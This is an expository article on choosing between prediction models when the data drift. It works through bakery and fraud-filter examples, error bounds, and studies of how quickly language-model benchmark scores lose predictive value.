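# Model selection from stale data in online prediction

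## Choosing a model when the data keep changing

Model selection means choosing one of several finished prediction models to use. When data keep arriving, as when a shop forecasts its sales every day or a bank screens every payment for fraud, the operator can switch models as results come in. Those results come from past data, but the chosen model will be used on future data. If the distribution that produces the data stays the same, a model's past performance is a fair guide to its future performance. Often the distribution changes over time, which is called *drift*, and then the model with the best recent record may do badly on the next stretch of data.

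### The cycle of scoring and choosing

Suppose a bakery forecasts each day how many loaves it will sell the next day. It has two forecasting programs. Forecaster A projects the sales of the past few weeks, and forecaster B starts from sales in the same weeks of the previous year. On the first of each month, the owner picks one program and uses it all month. The two programs are the *candidate models*, the finite set of m models from which the owner must choose (here m = 2). The *loss* is the penalty for one prediction, here the number of loaves by which a forecast misses. The *risk* of a model in a period is its expected loss on that period's data, which is roughly its average miss if the same kind of month were repeated many times.

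The work runs in a cycle:

1. A period ends, and its sales figures join the stock of past data.
2. The owner scores each candidate by its average loss over the most recent k periods, the *look-back window*.
3. The owner picks a candidate, usually the one with the lowest score.
4. That candidate makes every prediction for the next w steps, the *prediction window*. For the bakery a step is a day and w is about 30.
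5. The sales for those days come in. They settle the loss of the forecaster in use, and also the loss the other one would have had. The cycle starts again.

The last step requires the owner to know the day's demand. On a day when the bakery sells out, the owner learns only that demand was at least as large as the stock, and cannot score either forecaster properly. The textbook by Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, distinguishes full-information problems, in which the losses of all options are observed, from "bandit" problems, in which only the loss of the option in use is observed. The bakery has a full-information problem as long as it bakes enough bread to meet demand.

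The owner switches models only at month ends, so the months are also *blocks*, which are consecutive, non-overlapping stretches of b steps with model changes allowed only at the boundaries. If the owner chose a model every morning instead, each prediction window would be one day long, and consecutive look-back windows would overlap almost entirely.

Here are some invented figures, the average miss in loaves per day, with the months taken as equally long.

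| | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Forecaster B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

At the start of June, an owner who looks back three months sees an average loss of 7 loaves a day for A and 8 for B, and picks A. An owner who looks back one month sees 8 for A and 7 for B, and picks B. In June, A's average loss turns out to be 10 and B's is 6. The *excess risk* of a choice is the loss of the chosen model minus the loss of the best candidate, both on the data where the choice applies. The first owner's excess risk is therefore 4, and the second's is 0. The first owner was misled by the *past-future gap*, which is a model's average loss on the scoring data minus its average loss on the data where the owner uses it. With the three-month window, the gap is −3 for A and +2 for B, and the excess risk can be at most the difference between them, which is 5.

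Excess risk differs from *regret*, the standard measure in online learning, the field that studies decisions made in a loop with incoming data. Regret compares the total loss over the whole run with that of the best single option in hindsight. Over the four months that option is B, whose monthly averages sum to 30, against 31 for A. An owner who used B throughout would have zero regret, yet an excess risk of 3 in March and 1 in April. An owner who used A for two months and then B would total 26, less than the best single forecaster. When the data drift, regret can make poor choices look good because it compares them with a single option for the whole run.

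Papers set up the problem in slightly different ways. Qiao and Valiant (2021), in *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning*, compute excess risk from the average loss that occurred over the w steps, as the bakery example does. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use the expected loss in a period and allow a small batch of data from the current period before the choice. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), who forecast stock returns in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, judge the choice on a period with no data yet, which is the bakery's situation and is harder. They also use "excess risk" to mean the distance between a model and the best possible predictor, whether or not that predictor is among the candidates.

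### Why ordinary validation works, and where it breaks

A model's performance on the data used to build it doesn't reliably show how well it will do on new data. An extreme case, given by Seldin, is a rule that labels each new example by copying the label of the most similar stored example. The rule makes no errors on its stored examples, since each one is most similar to itself, however badly it does on other examples. The standard remedy is to split the data, using *training data* to build the models and separate *validation data* to score them. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the data at hand.

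Suppose that every example, old or new, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The validation examples were not used to build the model, so its loss on one of them has the same distribution as its loss on a future example. The average validation loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that the average of n validation losses is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043.

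Choosing among several models requires a wider margin. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. The more poor archers turn up, the more likely one of them is to hit the bull's-eye by luck. To cover m models at once, the 2/δ in the formula becomes 2m/δ, which for ten models raises the margin from 0.043 to about 0.055. The margin grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks towards zero with more data.

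All of this assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the validation examples. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set, provided that the test data are independent draws from the true target distribution. Drift breaks that condition. As data accumulate, the average loss still converges, but to the risk in the old periods. With a million sales records from last spring, the owner could tell very precisely which forecaster was better then, but not necessarily which is better now.

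Seldin distinguishes this failure from one caused by dependence between examples, which can make the average approach the risk more slowly than the formula implies, or never reach it, even when the distribution stays the same. The predictions themselves can also cause the drift. For example, a system forecasts congestion on a network link, operators reroute traffic in response, and the forecast is then wrong.

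Shuffling the data before the split does not help. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students the official test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on validation digits from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later created MNIST, a standard benchmark, by mixing both groups of writers into the training and test sets. That fix required samples from both populations, and future samples are not available when a model is chosen. Thomas and colleagues also measure how scores become less useful as they age. For time-ordered data such as product reviews, Seldin advises keeping the order, training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones. This exposes some of the drift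 before anyone relies on the model, but not the drift that occurs after the newest validation example.

### What can change, and how fast

A model predicts an outcome y from inputs x, such as the weekday, the weather and last week's sales. The joint distribution of x and y is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how outcomes depend on inputs. Either can change. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) illustrate a change in P(x) alone with a weather model that was trained on autumn days and starts to receive winter days. They illustrate a change in P(y|x) with a diagnostic model after a new strain of an illness appears, when the same symptoms indicate different diseases than before. In card fraud, they note, both change together.

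Terms for changes in data are used inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. A change in the inputs has several names, including "virtual drift" and "covariate shift". According to the table of synonyms in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), "concept shift" can mean either a changed relation between inputs and outcomes or a sudden change of any sort.

A change in the inputs can reverse the ranking of two models even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, the bakery might have two other forecasters, C and D. C ignores the weather and misses by 4 loaves on every dry day and 12 on every wet one. D misses by 6 whatever the weather. If it rains one day in ten, C's risk is 4.8 and C is the better choice. If it rains every second day, C's risk is 8 and D is better. The ranking flips once it rains on more than a quarter of days, although the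 relation between rain and sales has not changed. Capponi and colleagues make a related point that flexible models with many inputs can fail badly when the inputs shift, because the models are then applied to combinations that were rare in the training data.

Theorists often measure the size of a change by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same data. In the example, the probability of rain goes from 0.1 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.4. The measure is useful because a model's risk cannot change by more than the distance times the range of its loss. C's loss has a range of 8 loaves, so its risk could change by at most 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 loaves, which is how much it did change. But the measure is pessimistic as a guide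 to selection. If roadworks outside the bakery added five loaves to every forecaster's daily miss, the data would change a great deal but the best choice would stay the same. Selection depends only on the sign of the *performance difference*, the risk of one model minus the risk of another in the same period.

Changes also differ in pace. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) describes the four usual patterns, using a reader of online news as the example. In abrupt drift, one source of data replaces another at a single moment, as when the reader gets an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand and immediately wants different articles. In gradual drift, the old and new sources are both active for a while and the new one takes over bit by bit, as when someone thinking of buying a flat reads more and more property news. Early on, the new examples are easy to mistake for noise. Incremental drift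 passes through many intermediate sources, each barely different from the last, so the change is visible only over a long period. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as two distinct systems coexisting, and incremental drift as slight changes to the parameters of a single system at each step. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as the seasons do.

Which old data are useful depends on the pattern of change. If a rival bakery opened across the road four months ago, the last four months of data are informative and earlier data are probably misleading. If tastes are shifting slowly, data become gradually less useful with age, and there is no obvious cutoff. If the change recurs, last December's data may predict this December better than November's do, but a look-back window can include last December only if it also includes every month since. Han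 and colleagues use windows of this kind, and they list seasons and trends among the regularities their method does not exploit.

### Fitting models and scoring them

Old data serve both to fit models and to compare models whose parameters are already fixed, and staleness affects both uses. For fitting, *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) names three common policies: pool all the data, give older data exponentially smaller weights, or keep only the most recent data. Its own method interpolates between them. Model selection in the strict sense is the second use, and it requires deciding which past periods should count in the comparison.

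Han and colleagues took 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months and split each month's sales at random, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each month they trained two kinds of model (random forests and XGBoost, both built from decision trees) on training data from the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months, as far as the record reached. They used validation data to choose one of the ten resulting candidates and the month's test data to measure how good the choice was. The candidates therefore differ partly in the length of their training history, while the length of the look-back window for scoring them is a separate decision. A model with a long training history can score best on a short look-back window, and often should.

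Scoring a model also often requires less data than fitting one, so it need not reach as far back. The error bound that Capponi and colleagues derive for a fitted model contains a term that grows with the flexibility of the model class, so a complex model needs a long history even when part of that history is stale. Hoeffding's margin for scoring has no such term, so it is the same for a straight line and a large neural network, provided that the model is finished and the validation data were not used to build it.

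### Two kinds of guarantee

No method can guarantee much about a future unrelated to the past, so every theorem on this problem needs some basis. Some theorems rely on assumptions about the drift. Han and colleagues assume that each period has its own distribution, the data within a period are independent draws from it, and periods are independent of each other. The distributions may change in any way, but the guarantee weakens the further they move. The guarantee becomes concrete under a specific pattern, for instance when nothing has changed for the last K periods, or when a model's risk moves by at most Δ from one period to the next. The independence assumption is restrictive. Capponi and colleagues concede that financial returns depend on their own past, but adopt the assumption partly to isolate the effect of drift.

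The other approach assumes nothing about where the data come from. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019), even an adversary may choose the sequence, as long as the losses or numbers in it are bounded and it does not react to the predictions. A guarantee is possible because the algorithm can choose at random when to make its single forecast and how long a stretch the forecast covers. An adversary who fixed the sequence beforehand cannot have made every stretch at every length misleading. Qiao and Valiant's later paper extends the idea to model selection, where the algorithm chooses a window and a model, and its excess risk is measured against the best candidate on that window.

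Being free to choose when to predict is a strong assumption. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) points out that the results rely on being able to predict at any time, whereas people want a weather forecast mainly for days when they have outdoor plans. The bakery has to bake every morning, so it cannot choose when to forecast.

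## How a gap between past and future loss becomes selection error

An owner who forecasts every morning will sometimes pick the wrong program. The extra loss from a wrong pick depends on the gap between each program's past and future loss. A few lines of algebra give an upper bound on this extra loss that holds for any data. The bound is often much too high, and comparing the candidates two at a time gives a lower one.

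### Twice the largest gap

Write the past-future gap of a candidate f as gap(f) = past(f) − future(f), its average loss on the scoring data minus its average loss in use. Suppose ERM picks candidate a, because past(a) is the lowest, and b later turns out to be the best. Adding and subtracting the two past losses gives

future(a) − future(b) = [future(a) − past(a)] + [past(a) − past(b)] + [past(b) − future(b)].

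The left side is the excess risk. The middle bracket is zero or negative, since no candidate had a lower past loss than a. The outer brackets are −gap(a) and gap(b). Therefore

excess risk ≤ gap(b) − gap(a) ≤ 2 × (the largest gap among the candidates, ignoring signs).

The bakery owner who looked back three months had gaps of −3 and +2, so the excess risk could be at most 6 loaves, or 5 if we keep the signs of the gaps. The actual excess risk was 4 because A did better by one loaf on the past data, and the middle bracket subtracts that loaf.

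The factor of two cannot be reduced in general. Suppose two candidates have past losses of almost exactly 0.50, and the owner picks the one with the slightly lower loss. If its loss then rises to 0.60 while the other's falls to 0.40, the largest gap between past and future loss is about 0.10, but the selection error is 0.20.

Textbook treatments use this inequality when past and future data share one distribution, so the gaps are only noise. The lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* give the usual form: if every candidate's average loss on the sample is within ε/2 of its risk, the candidate with the lowest sample loss has a risk within ε of the lowest risk among the candidates. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) uses the same argument and adds a term for the distance between the best candidate and a benchmark that need not be a candidate.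 The algebra involves no probability, so it also holds when the gaps come from drift. Qiao and Valiant rely on an argument of this kind to choose a model for a future window even though an adversary may have chosen the sequence.

A wrong choice happens only if past loss makes the chosen model look better than it will be, or the best model look worse, or both. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, builds a bound for sliding-window validation from these two errors, with a different noise margin for each. The best model doesn't depend on the validation data, so its loss needs only an ordinary margin. The chosen model's loss may be low by luck, so its margin has to cover every candidate at once. With ten candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the chosen model's margin is a quarter larger than the best model's.

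### Only the performance difference matters

Now take two models, and let D be their performance difference (A minus B) in the target period. The owner has an estimate of D, namely the difference between their average losses over the look-back window, and picks A if the estimate is zero or negative and B otherwise. Lemma 4.1 of Han and colleagues is the inequality

excess risk ≤ |estimate of D − D|.

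The excess risk is at most the error in the estimate of D. If the owner picks the better model, the excess risk is zero. If the owner picks the worse one, the excess risk is |D|, and the estimate must be zero or have the opposite sign from D, so it is off by at least |D|.

The error in the estimate is gap(A) − gap(B), so any change that affects both gaps equally cancels. The roadworks that raise every forecaster's miss by five loaves make each gap −5. A bound of twice the largest gap in absolute value therefore allows an excess risk of 10 loaves, while the lemma allows none. Shared changes cancel for any number of candidates, because the first ceiling above was gap(b) − gap(a), which can never exceed the spread between the largest and smallest gaps. When Thomas and colleagues replaced the historical average with the latest month's score, their forecasts of model accuracy improved but their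 choice of model did not, because much of the improvement came from reducing errors that all the models shared.

So a good estimate of D is enough for a good choice, but it isn't necessary, because only the sign of D matters. At the start of June, the bakery's one-month window gave a difference of +1 loaf, while the true figure for June was +4. That error is large, but it didn't affect the choice, because B is the better option under either figure.

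Estimating the difference directly can cancel common random fluctuations as well as common drift, because both losses come from the same validation data, as Capponi and colleagues point out. For squared error, if two models predict p and q when the outcome is y, their losses differ by (p − q)(p + q − 2y), which is zero wherever the predictions agree. The noise in the comparison therefore shrinks as the models become more alike. Han and colleagues use this to prove a faster error rate when one of the two models is already close to the best possible predictor, the outcomes are bounded and the distribution of inputs stays fixed. They note that scoring each model separately cannot achieve this rate.

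### Two sources of error

The estimate of D can be wrong for two reasons. Let the *window average* be the average of the true performance differences over the periods in the look-back window, weighted by the number of scored items. Then

estimate − D = (estimate − window average) + (window average − D).

The bracket containing the estimate is random error from scoring a limited number of items. The other is the error from scoring on periods that differ from the target, which would remain even with unlimited data. Capponi and colleagues call the bounds on these errors the *cost of limited data* and the *cost of stale data*.

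Their cost of stale data is the largest value of |D in a past period − D in the target period| over the periods in the window. A longer window can only raise it or leave it unchanged, because a maximum over more periods cannot be smaller. Their cost of limited data comes from Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that uses the standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the random error is at most

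σ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 2R ln(2/δ)/(3n),

where n is the number of scored items in the window, σ the standard deviation of the loss difference on one item, and R the width of the range in which that difference can lie. It falls roughly as 1/√n. The ideal window has the smallest sum of the two costs. An owner cannot compute that sum, since both costs depend on the unknown distributions, although Han and colleagues estimate them by comparing windows of different lengths.

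Measuring staleness by the performance difference is more lenient than measuring it by the data. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) uses an intermediate measure called discrepancy. It is the most by which any candidate's expected loss at the next step exceeds its weighted average expected loss in the past, so it resembles the largest past-future gap with the noise removed. In one example, a marker moves around a ring, stepping back with probability p and forward otherwise, and each candidate predicts a fixed mixture of the two neighbouring positions. The marker's next position is one of two, while its past positions cover the whole ring, so the total variation distance between past and future is large. But each candidate's expected loss is the same wherever the marker stands, so the discrepancy is zero. Discrepancy is still calculated from one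 model at a time, so the roadworks would raise it by the full five loaves but leave the performance difference unchanged.

### An example with two fraud filters

A bank has two fraud filters, A and B. Each week its investigators determine whether 100 doubtful payments were fraudulent, and a filter's loss on a payment is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Until eight weeks ago, A was better, and the true difference, A's error rate minus B's, was −0.04. Then the fraudsters changed their methods, and the difference has been +0.04 since. B is now better, and choosing A causes four extra errors per 100 payments.

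If exactly one of the filters errs on a quarter of the payments, the loss difference on one payment has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average difference over one week's 100 payments then has a standard error of about 0.5/√100 = 0.05, which is larger than the difference the bank is trying to detect. If the error rates are 30% and 26% and the bank tested the filters on separate sets of payments, it would need about 60% more payments per filter for the same precision.

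With a window of k weeks, the standard error is 0.05/√k. The window average is +0.04 when k is at most 8. Longer windows include weeks when A was better, so the average falls to 0.04 × (16 − k)/k. The bank wrongly picks A when its estimate is below zero. Treating the estimate as normally distributed gives the probability of this error, which is multiplied by 0.04 to get the expected excess risk.

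| Window (weeks) | Window average | Standard error | Chance of choosing A | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.040 | 0.050 | 21% | 0.0085 |
| 4 | +0.040 | 0.025 | 5.5% | 0.0022 |
| 8 | +0.040 | 0.018 | 1.2% | 0.0005 |
| 12 | +0.013 | 0.014 | 18% | 0.0071 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.0125 | 50% | 0.0200 |
| 32 | −0.020 | 0.009 | 99% | 0.0395 |

For windows of up to eight weeks, the only problem is noise, and each added week helps. A 12-week window is almost as bad as a one-week window. At 16 weeks, the differences in loss from the old and new periods cancel exactly, so the bank picks the wrong model half the time. With 10,000 payments a week instead of 100, a one-week window would almost never fail, but the 16-week window would still fail half the time. The 32-week window gives the most precise estimate in the table but almost always leads the bank to the wrong model.

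With losses of 0 or 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1, so R is 2. For δ = 0.05, the error term for limited data is 0.185 for one week, 0.054 for eight, 0.037 for 16 and 0.026 for 32. The error term for stale data is zero up to eight weeks and 0.08 for anything longer. The sums are 0.185, 0.054, 0.117 and 0.106, and the eight-week window, which is the best, has the smallest. But the 32-week window has a smaller sum than the 16-week window, even though the 16-week window is better. This happens because the stale-data term is the largest past change, which is 0.08 whether the window contains one old week or a hundred.

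The bounds are also far too loose to forecast the damage. For the eight-week window, the excess risk is guaranteed with 95% probability to be at most 0.054, but the bank cannot lose more than 0.04 anyway. On real earnings and flight records, Baranovski found that the bound's noise terms alone were about 200 times the observed excess risk, and used the bound only to see which way the best weights move. That seems the right use of it here too.

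### The step that no past data reveal

The table is based on the assumption that the difference is still +0.04 when the bank uses its chosen filter. Whether that is reasonable depends on which period the bank is choosing for, and researchers have set up the problem in three ways.

Han and colleagues choose a model for the *current period*. They already hold some of that period's data, so a window of one period adds no error from stale data. This setup fits an operator who gets a few results early in the period and uses the chosen model for the rest of it. Measurements made this way leave out the error from stale data that the bakery faces.

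Capponi and colleagues select a model for the next period, so every look-back window ends one period before the target and includes the latest observed period. Their error term for stale data is a maximum over the periods in the window. Whatever the window's length, this term is therefore at least as large as the change in the performance difference from the latest observed period to the target. They give the example of an asset manager who fits a model in mid-1990 on the previous five years of data, just before the oil shock that August. No window could have included the shock.

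No rule that chooses between A and B from past data can avoid selection error in every case. Suppose two futures are possible after the same past. In one, B is better next week by an amount d, and in the other, A is better by d. Because the past data are the same in both, any rule picks A with the same probability p. Its expected excess risk is p × d in the future where B is better and (1 − p) × d in the future where A is better. These sum to d, so one of them is at least d/2. Capponi and colleagues prove a related result for fitted models. If past distributions can be up to a total variation distance V from the current one, every fitting method has a worst-case error of at least order V.

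Some assumption about the last step is therefore unavoidable. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the distribution changes little from one step to the next. They divide their discrepancy into two parts. The first compares the whole weighted sample with the last few observations, and they estimate it from data. The second compares those last observations with the next one, and they assume it is small. If consecutive distributions differ by at most γ in total variation and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the second part is at most 5.5γ when they use the last ten observations, and at most γ when they use only the last one, which is still one step old.

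A small change to the bank's example shows how much excess risk this step can add. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that the fraudsters switch methods again and the difference flips back to −0.04. The eight-week window's expected excess risk for next week then rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0024. Even a bank that knew every past difference exactly would pick B and have an expected excess risk of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. No window can remove that part, so a better window could reduce the excess risk by at most about 0.0004.

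Baranovski's target lies *s* periods ahead, and the paper describes its distribution as "never observed". The operator chooses between recipes for building a model, such as the depth of a decision tree, and refits the winning recipe on the most recent periods before using it. Baranovski assumes that distributions u periods apart differ by at most L × u^α in total variation, where L sets the speed of drift and α, between 0 and 1, its shape. The resulting bound on excess risk includes a term for the distance between the target and the recent data used for refitting. This term is at least L × s^α (or 1, if that is smaller) times the range of the loss, and reweighting the validation results does not change it. With L = 0.02, α = 1 and a target six periods ahead, the term is at least 12% of the range.

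For the bank, there is about a 23% chance that the filters' ranking will be reversed six weeks from now, allowing for switches back and forth. Even with perfect knowledge of the past, the expected excess risk is then 0.0094, higher than the 0.0085 from a single noisy week of scoring in the table. For a choice made a year ahead, it is close to 0.02, the same as choosing a filter by coin toss.

All these figures concern risk, or expected loss. Qiao and Valiant instead measure the loss that actually occurs, so their gap also includes chance variation within the prediction window. If the bank uses its filter on only 100 payments next week, the worse filter has a 21% chance of making fewer errors than the better one, even if nothing drifts and the bank chose correctly.

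## How quickly past scores stop predicting future ones

In the fraud example, the ranking flipped on a known date, so the bank could work out how much it lost by looking back too far. A real operator doesn't know that date and can only measure how fast old scores lose their predictive value. The largest set of such measurements is for language models. Their test questions are often dated, but the published score is usually one average over all of them.

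### Error by the age of the score

Thomas and colleagues scored 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions. Thirteen of the 19 are separate models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and the other six are Qwen3 models run again in their step-by-step "thinking" mode. The tasks include answering questions about the news, sorting patents into classes and judging whether a court decision cites a given case. The questions date from 1999 to 2025, and the sets range in size from 4,067 questions to about two million.

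A model's score in one year can serve as a forecast of its score in a later year, and the difference between the two is the forecast error. Errors grew with each extra year between the scores, from one year to eight. In monthly data, they rose steadily from one month to 48, and scores did not suddenly stop being useful at any age. The largest errors grew most, and the 90th-percentile error was 2.5 percentage points higher for four-year-old scores than for one-month-old ones.

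Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, became less accurate over the years at predicting scientific citations and more accurate on news questions. On both tasks, the latest year's accuracy was the best single predictor of the next year's.

Thomas and colleagues then compared several ways to forecast a model's next score. The pooled average counts all past scores equally, as most benchmarks do. Exponential smoothing is a running average in which older scores count for less, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained in advance to forecast time series. The last column is for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems grouped by release month, with results for 28 models. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

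| Forecast | Yearly, 12 benchmarks | Monthly, 10 benchmarks | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Predicting with the latest score instead of the pooled average reduces error by about a third in yearly data, a fifth in monthly data and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The gain is small in yearly data (one point) and monthly data (less than half a point), but it is seven points on LiveCodeBench. Scores also go stale much faster there. After closely related models were merged, the average error was 8.2 points for a one-month-old score and 18.7 points for a year-old one.

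The gain is still 39% when both the forecasts and the history use only months after each model's training data end. This restriction excludes older programming problems that the models may have memorised, which would make early scores misleadingly high.

A more serious limitation is that all the scoring was done in hindsight. The 19 open models date from 2024 and 2025, so nobody choosing a model for 2013 could have consulted Llama 3.1's score for 2012. The experiment keeps the models fixed and measures how fast the questions change. Its figures don't cover an operator who also gets new candidates every few months and so has a shorter record for each.

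### Better forecasts, worse choices

To test model selection, Thomas and colleagues took every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models, picked the model with the highest forecast from each, and checked whether it was the best in the next period. With yearly data, choosing by the latest score or by Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than choosing by the pooled average, and the advantage grew with longer shortlists. Both methods also roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two accuracy points below the best candidate.

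Pooling failed worst on a task where models assign scientific papers to subject categories. It selected Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in ten of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama, but scores from before the crossover still dominated the average, the same problem as with the bank's 32-week window.

With monthly data, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the pooled average did, but it led to worse choices of model. Selecting by the latest score found the best model less often and resulted in more choices that lost over two points.

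To measure how much of the gain came from shared errors, Thomas and colleagues subtracted from each forecast error the average error of all 19 models for that benchmark and period. The monthly gain from using the latest score then fell from 19.8% to 3.3%, while the yearly gain fell less, from 35.1% to 25.5%. Chronos-2's monthly gain fell from 38.2% to 23.3%, and it chose better than the pooled average.

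Long-run averages can predict future scores less accurately than recent scores do and still identify the better model. In an invented example, model X has averaged 70% over several years and model Y 68%. Then the questions get harder. Last month X happened to score 63.5% and Y 64%, and next month X will score 65% and Y 63%. The long-run averages are five points too high for both models, but choosing by them correctly selects X. Last month's scores are off by only 1.5 points for X and one point for Y, but choosing by them selects Y and loses two points.

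Sampling noise probably explains much of the monthly result, though Thomas and colleagues don't test this directly. Their court-citation task has 10,000 yes-or-no questions a year, or about 830 a month. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points over a year and 1.6 over a month. The latest month therefore gives the most current evidence of how hard the questions have become, but only weak evidence of which of two similar models is better. Smoothing over several recent months reduces the noise and keeps the evidence mostly current, which may be why exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 have the lowest monthly errors.

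The 45.1% on LiveCodeBench is therefore a gain in forecasting, not a measure of better model choices. An unknown part of it comes from months when the problems were harder or easier for all models.

A second experiment tested how well past evaluations predict which of two training policies will do better. The researchers trained language models either on all web text up to a cutoff year or on the last five years only, using five training recipes. They compared the policies by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the following year's documents. Choosing the policy that had done better in the most recent yearly evaluation was right in 97% of cases. On FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, choosing by five-year-old evaluations was right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. On biomedical abstracts and arXiv papers, old evaluations worked about as well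 as new ones. How long an evaluation remains useful evidently depends on the subject matter, so a single age limit for benchmark scores would make little sense.

### Harder data or a stale model

A model's score can fall because the model has gone out of date or because the new data are harder. If the data are harder, even a freshly trained model would do worse on them. Retraining helps only when the model is out of date.

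A model trained on the test period can separate them. Write L(s, t) for the loss, on held-out data from period t, of a model trained on period s. Then

L(s, t) − L(s, s) = [L(t, t) − L(s, s)] + [L(s, t) − L(t, t)].

The left side is the rise in loss that the operator sees. The first bracket is the change in difficulty, since it compares models each tested on their own period. The second is the extra loss from using a stale model, since it compares an old and a fresh model on the same data.

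*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares an old model with a retrained one by dividing the old model's accuracy by the retrained model's. In one of its tests, models must predict the recorded sex of American high-school students from the portraits in the Yearbook dataset. Around 1970, one method's accuracy dropped from 99% on its own period to 77% on later years. That was still about 90% of the retrained model's accuracy, which was therefore roughly 86%. This suggests that about 13 of the 22 percentage points were lost because the later portraits were harder, and about nine because the model was stale.

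Data can also get easier to predict over time. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) trained 21 image models on Yearbook portraits up to various cutoff years. Of those trained up to 1978, 18 were more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself. Their higher scores on later years could be mistaken for improvement in the models.

Thomas and colleagues used the second bracket to measure staleness in language models. They trained separate 411-million-parameter models on each year of three web collections and tested each model on every other year. The gap between a model's loss and that of a model trained on the test year grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years. It grew more when the training data came before the test year, as it does for any model in use, than when it came after.

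If the test period has little data, the fresh model used for comparison will be weak, and the old one will look better than it is. Iovine and colleagues cap their ratio at 1 when the old model wins. The method also needs labelled data from the test period, so it can explain a drop afterwards but can't predict one.

Choosing among models scored on the same periods doesn't require this correction, because shared changes in difficulty cancel. The correction matters when the records don't overlap. A model scored only in an easy spring can look better than one scored only in a hard autumn, and measuring each against a fresh model from its own season makes the comparison fairer.

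Language models' old scores may also be too high because the answers were in the training data. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and on puzzles posted after each model's training data ends. All nine do worse on the newer puzzles, by 6 points (Claude Opus 5.5) to 24 points (Grok 4.7). *Puzzling-Bench* does not establish whether the models had seen the old puzzles or the new ones are harder in ways that hurt weaker models more. There are only 56 newer puzzles, and only the three largest drops exceed twice their standard error. Either explanation would distort comparisons between models, since both affect some models more than others.

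Whether accuracy drops at all can depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline over 26 months when it tested eight models on questions that a language model had written from arXiv papers. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy fell after the training cutoff.

### Large drops and small selection errors

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their own period best lose accuracy fastest. On Yearbook, a large convolutional network, which analyzes a face through small local patches, fell from about 93% on its own period to 79% on later years. The smallest of the plain networks, which have no built-in assumptions about image structure, fell half as much, from 69% to 62%. They advise against choosing an architecture on current accuracy alone.

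The figures are right, but the number of points lost is a poor guide to which model to use.

Random guessing scores 50%, and the weaker, plain network started closer to that level. It lost about 37% of its margin over guessing, while the convolutional network lost about 32%. The convolutional network was also still the most accurate of all 21 models on later years.

Their tables show what an operator would lose by picking the top-scoring model at the cutoff. The gap and excess risk are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the model did worse later.

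| Trained up to | Most accurate at the cutoff | Past-future gap | Later accuracy | Best later accuracy | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | CNN-M | −17.4 | 81.4% | 82.9% | 1.5 |
| 1978 | ResNet-M | +1.7 | 90.4% | 91.4% | 1.0 |
| 2012 | CNN-L | +5.0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0 |

In the first row, the chosen model's accuracy fell by more than 17 points, and choosing it lost 1.5 points relative to the best choice. In the last row, where 2013 is the only later year, CNN-M tied with CNN-L at the cutoff, and choosing CNN-M would have lost half a point. Holzinger and Colletti's warning matters more over long horizons. Their curves of accuracy against age converge and then cross, so the early leaders are no longer ahead in the most distant years.

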